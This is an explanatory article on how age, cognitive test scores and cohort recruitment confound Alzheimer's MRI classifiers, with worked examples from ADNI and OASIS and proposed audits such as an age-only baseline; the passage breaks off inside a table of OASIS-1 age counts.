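# Confounding by age, cognitive scores and cohort composition in Alzheimer's disease MRI classifiers

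## What an Alzheimer's MRI classifier learns from, and how age can mislead it

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease that causes 60–70% of dementia cases. It kills nerve cells, usually starting in regions that serve memory, and the loss of tissue is visible on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). For about two decades, researchers have trained classifiers, computer programs that sort scans into categories, to distinguish the brains of Alzheimer's patients from those of people with normal cognition, called controls. Reported accuracies are often high, but high accuracy alone does not show that a classifier detects signs of disease, because patients and controls tend to differ in other ways, especially age. Healthy ageing also shrinks the brain, in many of the same places, so a classifier can do well by recognizing older brains. Cognitive tests are a further problem because doctors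 use them to make the diagnosis that the classifier has to predict.

### What structural MRI shows

Structural MRI records the brain's anatomy, not its activity. Most of this work uses T1-weighted images, in which white matter (the brain's wiring) looks bright, grey matter (where the cell bodies sit) looks darker and fluid looks nearly black. Each scan is a three-dimensional grid of small cubes, called voxels, often a millimetre across. The contrast between tissues is strong enough for software to trace a structure's outline and compute its volume. Researchers use this method to follow the hippocampus over time, as *Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease* describes. A T1-weighted scan shows the disease only as atrophy, the loss of tissue, because it cannot detect amyloid or tau, the two misfolded proteins that underlie the disease.

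Tau deposits appear early in the entorhinal cortex, a strip of the medial temporal lobe that connects the hippocampus with the rest of the cortex. They then spread through neighbouring memory structures and eventually across the whole cortex, according to the review *Brain and retina in Alzheimer's disease* (Banihashemi, Krance and colleagues, 2025). Atrophy follows a broadly similar course. In *Global and Medial Temporal MRI Morphometry in Alzheimer's Disease*, Thompson, Varsha and Goswami (2026) measured it in 3,593 scans of 1,385 people, dividing each volume by the size of the skull cavity to correct for head size. They also estimated how much each volume falls per year of age among controls. The last column below converts these rates into the difference between controls ten years apart in age.

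| Region | Alzheimer's patients against controls | Controls ten years older |
|---|---|---|
| Entorhinal cortex | 25% smaller | 2% smaller |
| Hippocampus | 20–21% smaller | 7% smaller |
| Total grey matter | 10–11% smaller | 4% smaller |
| Cerebral white matter | 4–5% smaller | 4% smaller |

In white matter, ten years of healthy ageing make about as much difference as the disease. In the hippocampus, a ten-year age gap produces a third of the disease effect. These rates come from comparing different people at different ages. Scans of the same people over time tend to show faster loss. Schultz, Schmitz-Koep and colleagues (2025), in *Lower hippocampal volumes at baseline are associated with higher volume loss*, found that 182 healthy older people lost 1.3% of the right hippocampus and 1.8% of the left each year, although the study changed scanners between visits, which may account for some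 of the measured loss. A classifier that sees one scan per person learns from differences between people, so the slower rates apply here.

### Where ageing and Alzheimer's overlap

The shrinkage starts well before old age. In *Medial Temporal Lobe Subregional Atrophy in Aging and Alzheimer's Disease* (2021), Chauveau, Kuhn and colleagues studied 209 cognitively normal adults aged 19 to 85 and found that decline began at about age 41 in the entorhinal cortex and 49 in the hippocampus. By the age at which dementia becomes common, the structures that Alzheimer's damages have already been shrinking for decades through normal aging.

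Banihashemi and colleagues report meta-analytic estimates that the Alzheimer's and normal distributions overlap by 25% for hippocampal volume, 30–38% for the entorhinal cortex and 45% for the whole brain. They interpret the first figure to mean that a quarter of Alzheimer's patients have a hippocampus within the normal range. The resemblance extends across many brain regions. In *Adult lifespan neurodegeneration is associated with memory decline independent of amyloid deposition*, Roe, Jagust and colleagues (2025) measured how fast each region changed in adults over 40 whose brain scans had stayed free of amyloid at every visit. Across regions, these rates had a correlation of 0.74 with the accelerated change in Alzheimer's patients. The "cortical signature" in *The Knight Alzheimer Research Imaging (KARI) dataset* averages the thickness of areas sensitive to early Alzheimer's atrophy, but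 it falls with age as well as with dementia.

The patterns of ageing and disease are not identical, though. The Aging Biomarker Consortium's *A framework of biomarkers for brain aging* associates normal ageing mainly with loss in the frontal and parietal lobes, the superior temporal cortex and the insula, and early disease with loss in the hippocampus, amygdala, entorhinal and inferior temporal cortex. *Structural progression of Alzheimer's disease over decades* compared lifelong volume curves for 61 grey-matter structures and found that 19 diverged between healthy people and patients, the amygdala and hippocampus most of all. *Distinct Brain Regions in Physiological and Pathological Brain Aging* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2019) measured cortical thickness in 5,498 people and found that ageing thinned most of the cortex but largely spared the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal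 lobe, and the inferior temporal region. Both regions thinned in patients with more advanced impairment, but the precuneus was relatively spared again in patients over 80, so the sign that best separates disease from ageing varies with age.

Some controls who seem to be ageing normally probably have Alzheimer's pathology, which builds up for years before symptoms appear. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Brain regions vulnerable and resistant to aging without Alzheimer's disease*, call the difficulty of excluding such people a major barrier to mapping normal ageing.

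### How researchers train a classifier

An Alzheimer's MRI classifier is trained on brain scans, each labeled with a clinical diagnosis. Doctors make that diagnosis mainly from symptoms and cognitive tests, not from brain pathology. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with the labels, and researchers then test it on people whose scans were not used in training.

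The older approach starts from measurements. Dukart, Schroeter and Mueller (2011), in *Age Correction in Dementia*, converted each scan into a map of grey-matter values and trained a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. With 80 patients and 79 controls it classified 83% correctly. In the linear version the method gives every measurement a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold:

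score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of measurements, w the list of weights and b a constant. Suppose a year of ageing subtracts a pattern **a** from the measurements, and the disease subtracts a pattern **d**. The score then moves by w · **a** for each year and by w · **d** for the disease. Ageing has no effect only if w · **a** is zero, and where the two patterns overlap, weights that pick up one will generally pick up the other. Dividing w · **d** by w · **a** gives the number of years of ageing that move the score as much as the disease does. On Thompson and colleagues' figures, this would be about thirty years for a classifier using hippocampal volume alone and about ten for one using white matter.

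Convolutional neural networks skip the measurement step. A 3D network slides small filters across the whole volume, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge between tissue and fluid, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. The final layer gives a probability of Alzheimer's. Training lowers a loss, commonly the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The loss doesn't refer to the hippocampus or to disease, so any pattern in the image that helps predict the label will lower it.

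Labelled scans are scarce, so many recent systems are first pretrained on unlabelled ones. In *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases*, Kaczmarek, Szeto and colleagues (2025) pretrained a network on 44,958 scans of 18,759 people. They made two altered copies of each scan by cropping, rotating or changing the contrast, and trained the network to give the copies similar internal representations while keeping those of different scans apart. They then fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on a small labelled set of 53 Alzheimer's patients and 53 controls.

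Other models differ in their training or input. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) introduced Alcmaeon, which learns by reconstructing images from a collection of more than 425,000 volumes and derived maps. *Towards generalisable foundation models for brain MRI* (Mazher, Parker and Alexander, 2026) describes BrainFound, which processes each brain as a sequence of 2D slices.

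Pretrained networks still encode age. Kaczmarek and colleagues froze their pretrained network, added a single linear layer and estimated healthy people's ages with an average error of 5.9 years. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 4.35 years. Another pretrained model, BrainIAC, is routinely tested on both brain-age prediction and the detection of mild cognitive impairment, according to *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?* (2026). The same representation serves both tasks, so anyone fine-tuning it for diagnosis starts with features that already make age easy to predict.

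### What the scores measure

Sensitivity is the share of patients a classifier correctly labels as patients, and specificity is the share of controls it correctly labels as controls. Accuracy is the share of all people it labels correctly, which can be misleadingly high when one group is much larger. Kaczmarek and colleagues' test set had 216 healthy people and 15 with Alzheimer's. A program that labeled everyone healthy would have an accuracy of 93.5% and a sensitivity of zero. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be 50%, the same as guessing.

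All four depend on a threshold, the score above which the program says "Alzheimer's". The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient scores higher than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test set above contains 15 × 216 = 3,240 such pairs. The fine-tuned network's average AUC of 0.929 means that it ordered about 3,010 of them correctly, against 0.869 for the same architecture trained from scratch. (For comparison, hippocampal volume alone reaches 0.91 in a meta-analysis that Banihashemi and colleagues cite, though on other people's scans. It drops to 0.73 for mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline short of dementia.)

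None of these scores reflects why an answer was right. If the patient in a pair is 82 and the control is 66, the classifier can pick out the patient just by recognising the older brain.

### The cohorts and the two rating scales

A few research collections supply most of the scans. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American project launched in 2003, follows controls, people with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) and people with Alzheimer's dementia over repeated visits. *GeoSAE* (Nerrise, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 13,218 ADNI scans from 1,974 people with a mean age of 74.6. ADNI also supplied nearly half the scans on which Kaczmarek and colleagues pretrained their network.

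OASIS, the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies, comes from St Louis. OASIS-1 has one imaging session for each of 416 adults, including healthy people as young as 18. OASIS-2 follows 150 people aged 60 to 96 over two or more visits. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) began with 1,112 people, most of them healthy. Researchers often reserve it as an external test set for models trained on ADNI, as Nerrise and colleagues did with 1,266 scans from 690 participants.

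Descriptions of these cohorts repeatedly use two scales. The Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) is a short test of orientation, memory, attention and language, scored from 0 to 30, where lower scores are worse. In Dukart and colleagues' ADNI sample, the controls averaged 28.7 and the patients 23.6. The Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR) is based on an interview with the person and someone who knows them well, and runs from 0 (no dementia) through 0.5 (very mild), 1 (mild) and 2 (moderate) to 3 (severe). The two scales broadly agree. Among Lee and colleagues' Alzheimer's patients, the average MMSE fell from 21.3 at CDR 0.5 to 18.6 at CDR 1 and 12.6 at CDR 2 or 3.

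### How age gets into the label and the image

Age changes the scan directly by shrinking even healthy brain tissue. It also raises the risk of Alzheimer's, which shrinks tissue too. The incidence of Alzheimer's doubles every five years after 65, so the yearly risk at 85 is about sixteen times the risk at 65. A confounder is a variable that is associated with the label and also alters the image, and age is a strong one. When Nerrise and colleagues examined the internal features of BrainIAC, they had to correct for age before naming any of them, because otherwise nearly every feature would have looked related to Alzheimer's.

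How strongly age and diagnosis are linked in a dataset depends on how participants were recruited. Lee and colleagues recruited controls from people attending a preventive check-up and patients from a memory clinic. The controls averaged 64 years and the Alzheimer's patients 73. If ages in both groups are roughly bell-shaped, age alone would rank a random patient above a random control about 78% of the time. Dukart and colleagues chose controls to match their patients, and the two groups averaged 75.8 and 75.7 years, so age alone would do little better than chance. Ageing and Alzheimer's work the same way in Seoul as in North America, but a classifier trained on the first sample could learn to treat signs of ageing as signs of disease, which would help it little in the second.

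Matching the groups' average ages does not remove the effects of ageing from the images, however. Dukart and colleagues cite an earlier finding that software trained to estimate age from T1-weighted scans overestimates the age of people with mild Alzheimer's by about ten years. A young patient's scan can resemble an older control's, so a classifier may confuse the two even in a perfectly matched sample.

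A confounder is a property of the data, and a classifier that exploits it has learned a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the disease sign the classifier is supposed to detect. For a shortcut to form, the attribute must be readable from the image and correlated with the label, and the classifier must learn to use it during training. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues, 2025) showed all three steps for sex. Their networks could identify sex from ADNI scans with F1 scores (a measure combining precision and sensitivity) of 0.87 to 0.93. They then built training sets in which one sex supplied most of the patients and the other most of the controls, and reversed the pattern in the test set. Performance dropped markedly. The drop was smaller for race, which they tested on far fewer scans. They did not run the experiment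 for age, but age meets the first two conditions at least as well as sex does: it can be read from the scan, and in many cohorts it correlates with diagnosis even when no one has built the training set that way.

Label leakage is a different fault, and it lies in the inputs. It occurs when a model receives information that went into the label, as when someone feeds it the MMSE score that helped a doctor decide on the diagnosis. Age is not leakage in this sense. (Authors also say "leakage" when scans of one person land in both the training and the test data, so that the network can recognise the individual. That is the target of the subject-level splits in *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026), which keep all of a person's scans on one side.)

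### When it is legitimate to use age

An 85-year-old is more likely to have Alzheimer's than a 65-year-old, and doctors take this into account, so a model that ignores age loses useful information. Some of the brain change attributed to ageing may matter too. Roe and colleagues found that brain change in healthy adults was associated with declining memory, whether or not they had amyloid. If some controls also have silent disease, removing all age-related change from the scans would remove some signs of disease as well.

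The disagreement is mostly about what the score is meant to show. Age is a fair input if the claim is that a system predicts diagnoses in people like those in its cohort. But accuracy that comes from age doesn't support the stronger claim that the system has learned to read signs of Alzheimer's in the scan, since a date of birth would have supplied the same information. Researchers in this field usually want to make the stronger claim. The weaker claim also holds only while age and diagnosis stay linked as they were in the cohort. That link may not hold in a memory clinic, where the patients without Alzheimer's may be just as old as those with it.

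A positive result can also mislead in practice, because what it implies depends on how likely the person was to have Alzheimer's before the scan. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the result's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the result occurs in people with the disease than in people without it. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity gives a positive result in 80% of patients and 20% of controls, a likelihood ratio of 4. If someone's chance of Alzheimer's before the scan is 2%, the odds are 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. A positive result raises them to 0.082, a probability of about 7.5%. For someone who starts at 30%, the same result raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of about 63%.

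Age may account for much of the difference between 2% and 30%, so the doctor has already used it in setting the starting point. The calculation is right only if the factor of 4 measures what the image adds *among people of the same age*. Suppose that the odds of an Alzheimer's label at the older person's age were three times the overall odds in the training cohort, and that the classifier learned this pattern from how the brain looks. Its output would then reflect a factor of 12 (4 × 3), where the 3 comes from age. A doctor who applied all 12 to the 30% starting point would count age twice and arrive at 84% instead of 63%. For the younger person, the estimate would be too low. If the odds of the label at that age were a third of the overall odds, the factor of 4 would shrink to 1.33 and the 2% would rise only to 2.6%, nearly hiding a real sign of disease in the scan.

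## Trace how cognitive scores enter the diagnostic label and the inputs

Like age, cognitive test scores can be counted twice, once in the diagnosis and again in the classifier's inputs. Checking a classifier therefore starts with how participants in the cohort were diagnosed, before any modelling.

### How cohorts make the label

AddNeuroMed, a European study with six scanning sites, recruited people under nearly the same rules as ADNI. *The Effect of Age Correction on Multivariate Classification in Alzheimer's Disease* (Falahati, Ferreira and colleagues, 2015) pooled 1,082 people from the two cohorts and listed the entry criteria. The last column of the table below gives the average MMSE in that sample.

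| Group | MMSE needed | CDR needed | Other requirements | Average MMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24–30 | 0 | Few depressive symptoms | 29.1 |
| MCI | 24–30 | 0.5 | Memory complaints, normal daily activities, few depressive symptoms | 27.0 |
| Alzheimer's | No range given | 0.5 or more | Standard clinical criteria for probable Alzheimer's | 22.2 |

The doctors used cognitive scores but not MRI to make these diagnoses, so only the scan is independent evidence. Controls and people with MCI must fall in the same MMSE range, so the CDR has to separate them. The entry criteria guarantee that the rule "CDR above 0 means patient" would classify every control and Alzheimer's patient correctly. MMSE alone would do almost as well, with an AUC of about 0.96 if the scores in each group were roughly bell-shaped and had the averages and spreads that Falahati and colleagues report.

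ADNI's doctors also use a clinical interview, a general assessment of cognition and daily function, and Logical Memory II, in which the person retells a short story after a delay, according to *Functional and Clinical* (Warren and Moustafa, 2026). Story recall determines the grade of MCI. In ADNI's later phases, the impairment is "early" if the recall score is about 1 standard deviation below the norm for the person's education and "late" if it is about 1.5 below, according to *Homology-based Morphometry of Brain Atrophy* (Quiccione, Pirashvili and colleagues, 2026).

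The diagnostic label in OASIS-2 comes from a single scale, the CDR, as *Explainable machine learning for predicting longitudinal dementia status* (Ghiasi, Falck and colleagues, 2026) points out. The dataset's 373 imaging sessions come from 72 people who stayed free of dementia throughout (190 sessions), 64 who had dementia from the start (146 sessions) and 14 who developed it during the study (37 sessions). The last group is labelled "converted" at every session, even before the decline. In the dementia-free group, the label matches the CDR almost perfectly. *A Study on Psychometric Assessment Data for Autonomous Dementia Detection* (Barnes, 2022) found only two sessions in that group with a CDR above 0.

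### Four uses of a score

A cognitive score can have four roles in a study, and each needs a different check. If the score defines the label, as the CDR does in OASIS-2, researchers can read the cohort's protocol and list every test the doctors consulted. If it is an input, they can remove it, retrain the model and measure how far performance falls. Some researchers validate a model by showing that its output correlates with MMSE, but this is weak evidence unless the correlation also holds within one diagnostic group and among people of similar age. MMSE and CDR also show how ill the recruited patients were, so researchers can publish the distribution of scores and report results separately for mild and severe cases.

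One test often serves several of these purposes. In ADNI, MMSE scores help to set the diagnostic label and describe the patients' severity, and many researchers also use them as model inputs or correlate their results with them. Any of these uses may therefore contribute to agreement between a model and MMSE.

### Education and age shift the scores as well

Neither scale measures disease alone. Barnes notes that low education, limited literacy or a poor background can lower someone's MMSE score, as can arthritis or paralysis. The CDR relies on an informant, so it is hard to use with people who live alone. In OASIS-2, MMSE scores correlate only weakly with years of education (0.19), but few participants had little schooling.

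Because education affects cognitive scores, a fixed cut-off favours well-educated controls. Someone with a healthy brain and six years of schooling who scores 23 on the MMSE cannot join ADNI as a control, because the minimum is 24, while a retired professor may lose a good deal of ability and still score 28. Consistent with this, Falahati and colleagues' controls averaged 14.3 years of education and their Alzheimer's patients 12.0. In OASIS-2, the averages were 15.1 years across dementia-free sessions and 13.7 across dementia sessions. Education alone would give an AUC of about 0.64 in either sample. Some of the gap may instead reflect the higher risk of dementia among people with less education, and these averages cannot separate the two explanations.

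Clinicians can correct for background by converting a raw score into a z-score:

z = (score − average of comparable healthy people) / their standard deviation

The protocol in *Details of Gold-Standard Diagnostic Assessment* uses z-scores from published norms, or demographically corrected scores, to sort people into normal, MCI and dementia groups. ADNI adjusts its story-recall cut-offs for education, but Quiccione and colleagues mention no adjustment for age. Recall tends to weaken with age, even in healthy people. If a cut-off ignores this, a healthy 85-year-old is more likely to fall below it than a healthy 65-year-old. Age then affects the label directly, as well as through its effects on the brain.

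When doctors adjust a cognitive score for education before making the diagnosis, a model given the raw score and years of schooling can reconstruct the adjustment. Education may then look like an important predictor partly because the model uses it to adjust the raw score.

### What OASIS-2 classifiers achieve without the CDR

OASIS-2 includes a spreadsheet of ages, test scores and three brain measurements: skull volume, brain volume as a share of skull volume, and the factor by which software scales the head to a template. Many researchers have trained models on the spreadsheet without using the images. Ghiasi and colleagues reviewed this work and found that several studies used the CDR as an input. Alshamlan and colleagues reported the highest accuracy, 99.08%, with a logistic regression, and all their feature-selection methods ranked the CDR among the five best predictors. Dhakal and colleagues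 reached 96.8%, also with the CDR.

Barnes dropped the converted group and trained seven types of model on seven sets of inputs, with and without each score. The best models reached 99.4% accuracy, and only when their inputs included the CDR. They misclassified two of the 317 sessions, both dementia-free with a CDR of 0.5. These models had learned the definition of the label, since the untrained rule "CDR above 0 means dementia" makes the same two errors and so reaches the same accuracy.

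Ghiasi and colleagues tested how well classifiers perform without the CDR, keeping MMSE, age, sex, education, socioeconomic status and the brain measurements as inputs. They split the data by participant, with 80% of participants in the training set and the rest in the test set. They trained five algorithms, four based on decision trees and one support vector machine, to sort sessions into the three groups. They ran each algorithm once with the original variables and once with added variables for how fast a person's scores and brain measurements were changing.

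The best accuracy was 69.7%, reached by a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) with the original variables and by LightGBM, another tree method, with the added ones. The support vector machine had the highest AUC, 0.891. LightGBM identified all 17 dementia sessions in the test set but only 5 of the 12 sessions from people who converted, while the support vector machine identified 15 of the dementia sessions and 7 of the converters' sessions. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that realistic performance is "markedly lower once leakage is eliminated."

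### How much of the drop is due to the CDR?

The studies differ in more than their use of the CDR, so the fall from 99.1% to 69.7% does not measure the CDR's contribution. Alshamlan and colleagues merged the converted group with the dementia group to leave two categories, while Ghiasi and colleagues kept three. None of the earlier studies they reviewed reported keeping each person's sessions on one side of the split. Battineni and colleagues included the CDR in a three-group model and reached about 70%, the same as Ghiasi and colleagues did without it, so including the CDR does not guarantee good performance.

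A fair comparison would change only the CDR. Ghiasi and colleagues reran their models with it, but they put the results in an appendix and give no figure for the change in the article itself. Their published counts allow an estimate. The test set held 76 sessions, of which 12 were labelled converted, 17 with dementia and 47 without. The simple CDR rule never assigns the label "converted", so it gets those 12 wrong, and it gets at least 62 of the other 64 right. Its accuracy would be 82–84%, without any training. On this test set, knowing the CDR therefore raises accuracy by at least 12 to 14 percentage points over the best model. The rest of the 29-point gap comes from the different groupings, the different splits and chance.

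Barnes's comparison, which keeps the task and the folds the same, gives a similar figure. Without the CDR or MMSE, a random forest still reached 85.5%, 14 points below the best models with the CDR. But Barnes reports no subject-level split. A person's sex, education and skull size hardly change between visits, so the forest may have recognized people from their other sessions. The 85.5% is therefore probably too high and the 14-point drop too small. (Ghiasi and colleagues write that no supervised OASIS-2 study had systematically removed the CDR while keeping MMSE. One of Barnes's seven input sets did exactly that.)

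The 69.7% accuracy is also uncertain. If all 76 sessions were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 10 points either way, but they come from only 30 people, and counting each person once would widen the margin to about 16 points. A program that always answered "no dementia" would be right in 47 sessions (61.8%), only six fewer than the best model.

The benchmark also doesn't show what the brain measurements contribute. MMSE stayed in the inputs, and doctors had already used it to help assess these people. Ghiasi and colleagues estimated the importance of each variable by shuffling its values between sessions and measuring how much performance fell. With the original variables, education ranked first in all four tree methods, with an importance of 26–40%, compared with under 2% in the support vector machine. Once they added the measures of change, MMSE ranked first in the support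 vector machine. Their benchmark removes the worst leak, but the best tree models seem to rely more on education than on brain measurements.

### Comparing the scan with the scores

A well-known network that Qiu and colleagues published in *Brain* in 2020 shows why a score-only result matters. They trained it on 417 ADNI participants and tested it on three other cohorts. The review *Machine Learning and Novel Biomarkers for the Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* reports AUCs of 0.996 for ADNI, 0.974 for AIBL, 0.954 for the US National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center and 0.876 for the Framingham Heart Study, and says the network outperformed 11 neurologists. It presents the network as a way to diagnose Alzheimer's with MRI.

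The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported that one network turned each MRI scan into a map of disease probability and a second network classified the map. The version that performed best also received age, sex and MMSE. MMSE alone would have an AUC of about 0.96 in Falahati and colleagues' similar sample, so it could account for most of the headline AUC of 0.996 in ADNI. The image-only model's AUC measures the scan's own performance, and the combined model's gain over a model with only age, sex and MMSE measures what the scan adds, so neither can be read from the headline AUC alone. The later *Multimodal deep learning for Alzheimer's disease dementia assessment* describes models that accept flexible combinations of scans, cognitive tests and other clinical information, as such comparisons require.

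Warren and Moustafa left ADNI's diagnostic tests out of the inputs, citing label leakage. They used functional MRI, which records brain activity instead of structure, from 26 patients and 26 controls. With the images alone, their network classified 30 of the 52 people correctly (58%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. Adding six measures from five other tests raised accuracy to 90%. Nearly all the measurable performance therefore came from the tests, but they did not report a model with the tests alone, so it is unclear whether the scans contributed to the 90%.

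Leaving out the named tests also removes less information about the diagnosis than it seems to, because people who do badly on one memory test usually do badly on others. The tests that Warren and Moustafa kept include the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short examination that measures much the same abilities as MMSE, and ADAS13, a longer cognitive scale. Neither is on their list of ADNI's diagnostic tests.

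Vázquez-García, Martínez-Murcia and colleagues (2026), in *An Explainable Framework for the Relationship between Dementia and Metabolism Patterns*, measured how well such a test predicts the diagnosis by itself. They used PET scans of the brain's glucose use, not MRI, and kept each person's scans in one part of the data. A simple classifier distinguished Alzheimer's patients from controls with 80% accuracy using the features their network extracted from the scans, and the same type of classifier reached 96% using only ADAS13. ADAS13 can predict the diagnosis this accurately without being part of it, because it measures the kind of impairment that the diagnosis describes.

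The scan can still be useful. Vázquez-García and colleagues were trying to show how severity appears in the brain, and tested classification only as a side question. A scan might also help where cognitive testing is unreliable or impossible, which was Barnes's reason for leaving the scores out. In that setting, only the result without scores matters. In a memory clinic, where the doctor already has the scores, a scan is worth adding to the model only if it improves on the scores alone.

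### Why a correlation with MMSE is weak evidence

Researchers who keep scores out of the inputs often bring them back to validate the result. Quiccione and colleagues developed a measure of atrophy from topology, the mathematics of shape. For each slice of a T1-weighted scan, their software finds rings of tissue around cavities and records how deeply the tissue would have to erode before each ring disappeared. Thin tissue gives low values. Adding up the slices gives one number per brain, which in ADNI had these correlations:

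| Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hippocampal volume | 0.61 |
| Age | −0.48 |
| MMSE | 0.39 |
| Skull volume | 0.14 |

Quiccione and colleagues take these figures together as a sign that the measure tracks clinically relevant atrophy and doesn't merely reflect age or brain size. But the measure correlates more strongly with age than with MMSE. Based on the squared correlations, it shares 23% of its variation with age and 15% with MMSE.

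Age is probably not the main source of the MMSE correlation here, because the diagnostic groups were of similar ages. The partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of age from both quantities, allows a rough check:

r(feature, MMSE | age) = (r_fm − r_fa · r_ma) / √[(1 − r_fa²)(1 − r_ma²)]

The subscripts f, m and a stand for the feature, MMSE and age. If MMSE had a correlation of −0.2 with age in this sample, the 0.39 would fall only to 0.34.

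The diagnosis itself is the larger problem. Patients have lower MMSE scores than controls because the label depends partly on the test. Any feature that differs between the two groups will therefore correlate with MMSE when researchers pool them, even if it has no relation to MMSE among patients or among controls. In that case the pooled correlation is the product of two others:

r(feature, MMSE) = r(feature, group) × r(MMSE, group)

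Quiccione and colleagues' 201 controls and 133 Alzheimer's patients differed by 1.08 standard deviations on the topological measure, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.47 between the measure and group membership. The correlation between MMSE and group membership is about 0.80. If the measure and MMSE were related only through group membership, the correlation between them would be the product of these two values, about 0.37. This is close to the 0.39 they report for a larger sample that also includes people with MCI, so the reported correlation adds almost no information beyond the group difference.

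The same formula shows how a feature that records only age can pass such a test. Suppose the patients are nine years older than the controls, as in the sample from Seoul that Lee and colleagues studied. If the groups were equal in size and their MMSE scores were as far apart as in ADNI, the feature's correlation with MMSE would be about 0.38 in absolute value. It would look as well validated as the topological measure, but would contain no information about disease beyond what age provides. Quiccione and colleagues have better evidence for their topological measure, because they still found a difference between patients and controls when they compared people in the same half of the age range with similar head sizes.

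A yardstick is weaker still if it took part in training. Vázquez-García and colleagues' network compresses each PET scan into eight numbers and learns to rebuild the scan from them. Its training loss also rewards the first number, z₀, for correlating with ADAS13 and the second, z₁, for correlating with age:

loss = reconstruction error + regularization − α₀ · r(z₀, ADAS13) − α₁ · r(z₁, age)

In people outside the training set, z₀ had a correlation of 0.79 with ADAS13, so the scans contain information about cognition. But this correlation isn't independent evidence that z₀ marks the disease, because the loss function trained the network to make z₀ correlate with ADAS13. The correlation of 0.48 with hippocampal volume is lower but more informative, because hippocampal volume was not used in training.

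### How ill the patients are

Scores also determine how hard the task is. Quiccione and colleagues took the first available scan of each control and each person with MCI, but the last available scan of each Alzheimer's patient. They did this deliberately, to see whether the measure captured clear cases. The patients averaged 20.1 on MMSE, and the AUC against controls was 0.895. Between controls and people with MCI, who averaged 27.1, the AUC was only 0.699. (MMSE alone would have an AUC of about 0.96 for the Alzheimer's comparison.)

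OASIS-2 patients are less impaired than ADNI patients, with an average MMSE score of 24.5 across sessions and scores of 28 or higher in a quarter of them. If a classifier does worse on OASIS-2 than on ADNI, it may have learned something specific to ADNI, or the OASIS-2 patients may just have less atrophy. Falahati and colleagues found that classifiers tend to miss patients with higher MMSE scores. Accuracy figures from two cohorts are comparable only if their patients are similarly impaired, so researchers should report results at each CDR stage alongside the overall figure.

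### What to remove and what to report

The first step is to list, from the cohort's protocol, every variable the doctors used to make the diagnosis and anything calculated from those variables, such as a change in CDR between visits. For ADNI, the list includes MMSE, CDR and Logical Memory. A model meant to detect disease should not use any of the listed variables as inputs. Related tests such as ADAS13 can stay if the model is meant to combine sources of information, but then the results need to show how well the tests perform without the scan.

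Measuring what a scan adds to cognitive scores takes three models, trained and tested on the same people: one with the scores, one with the scan and one with both. The scan-only model shows how well the image classifies by itself. The difference between the combined and score-only models shows what the image adds to information the doctor already has. The score-only model should also include age, sex and education, because otherwise a scan that only reveals someone's age would appear to improve on the tests. A model using the scores that determine the diagnosis is a useful ceiling, provided the researchers label it as such. On OASIS-2, this comparison would have shown immediately that 99% was the accuracy of a single rule. The margin of error should be calculated from the number of people rather than the number of sessions.

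## Measure how well age alone predicts the label

Once researchers know how doctors made the label, they can measure how well age alone predicts it, using only the age and diagnosis of everyone in the dataset. An image classifier that scores no higher than age alone may have learned only to recognise older brains.

### The age audit

The audit starts with two histograms, one of the controls' ages and one of the patients', counting each person once however many scans they had. The standardised mean difference, d, then puts the gap between the two averages on a common scale:

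d = (average age of patients − average age of controls) / √[(s_p² + s_c²) / 2]

Here s_p and s_c are the standard deviations of the patients' and the controls' ages. If both groups are roughly bell-shaped, the AUC of age alone follows from d:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The OASIS sample in *How reproducible are data-driven subtypes of Alzheimer's disease atrophy?* (2024) had 736 controls with an average age of 67.4 (standard deviation 8.2) and 302 patients with an average age of 72.6 (standard deviation 7.6). These ages give a d of about 0.66 and an AUC of 0.68.

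The formula is useful when a paper gives only averages and spreads. Researchers who have the dataset can compare every patient with every control and count the pairs in which the patient is older, scoring a tie as half. They should also check what range of ages the two groups share. Outside that range, age identifies the group without error, and no statistical correction can separate age from disease because the other group has nobody of the same age.

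A non-imaging baseline extends the audit to variables besides age. It is usually a logistic regression that predicts the label from age, sex and education, trained and tested on the same people as the image classifier.

### A worked example: OASIS-1

OASIS-1 has 416 people aged 18 to 96, of whom 100 have a CDR above 0. All 100 are over 60, but 218 of the 316 controls are under 60, including 138 under 30. *Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS)* (Marcus, Wang and colleagues, 2007) gives the number in each decade of age, and the dataset's fact sheet, *Cross-Sectional Data Across the Adult Lifespan* (OASIS, 2007), has the same counts.

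The table below calculates the AUC of age from these counts. The fourth column gives the number of controls younger than each patient, plus half of those in the same decade. Multiplying it by the number of patients gives the number of patient-control pairs that age ranks correctly.

| Age | Controls | Patients | Younger controls per patient | Correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 218 | 0 | – | – |
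| 60s | 25 | 15 | 218 + 12.5 = 230.5 | 3,457.5 |
| 70s | 35 | 48 | 218 + 25 + 17.5 = 260.5 | 12,504 |
| 80s | 30 | 32 | 218 + 60 + 15 = 293 | 9,376 |
| 90 and over | 8 | 5 | 218 + 90 + 4 = 312 | 1,560 |
| Total | 316 | 100 | | 26,897.5 |

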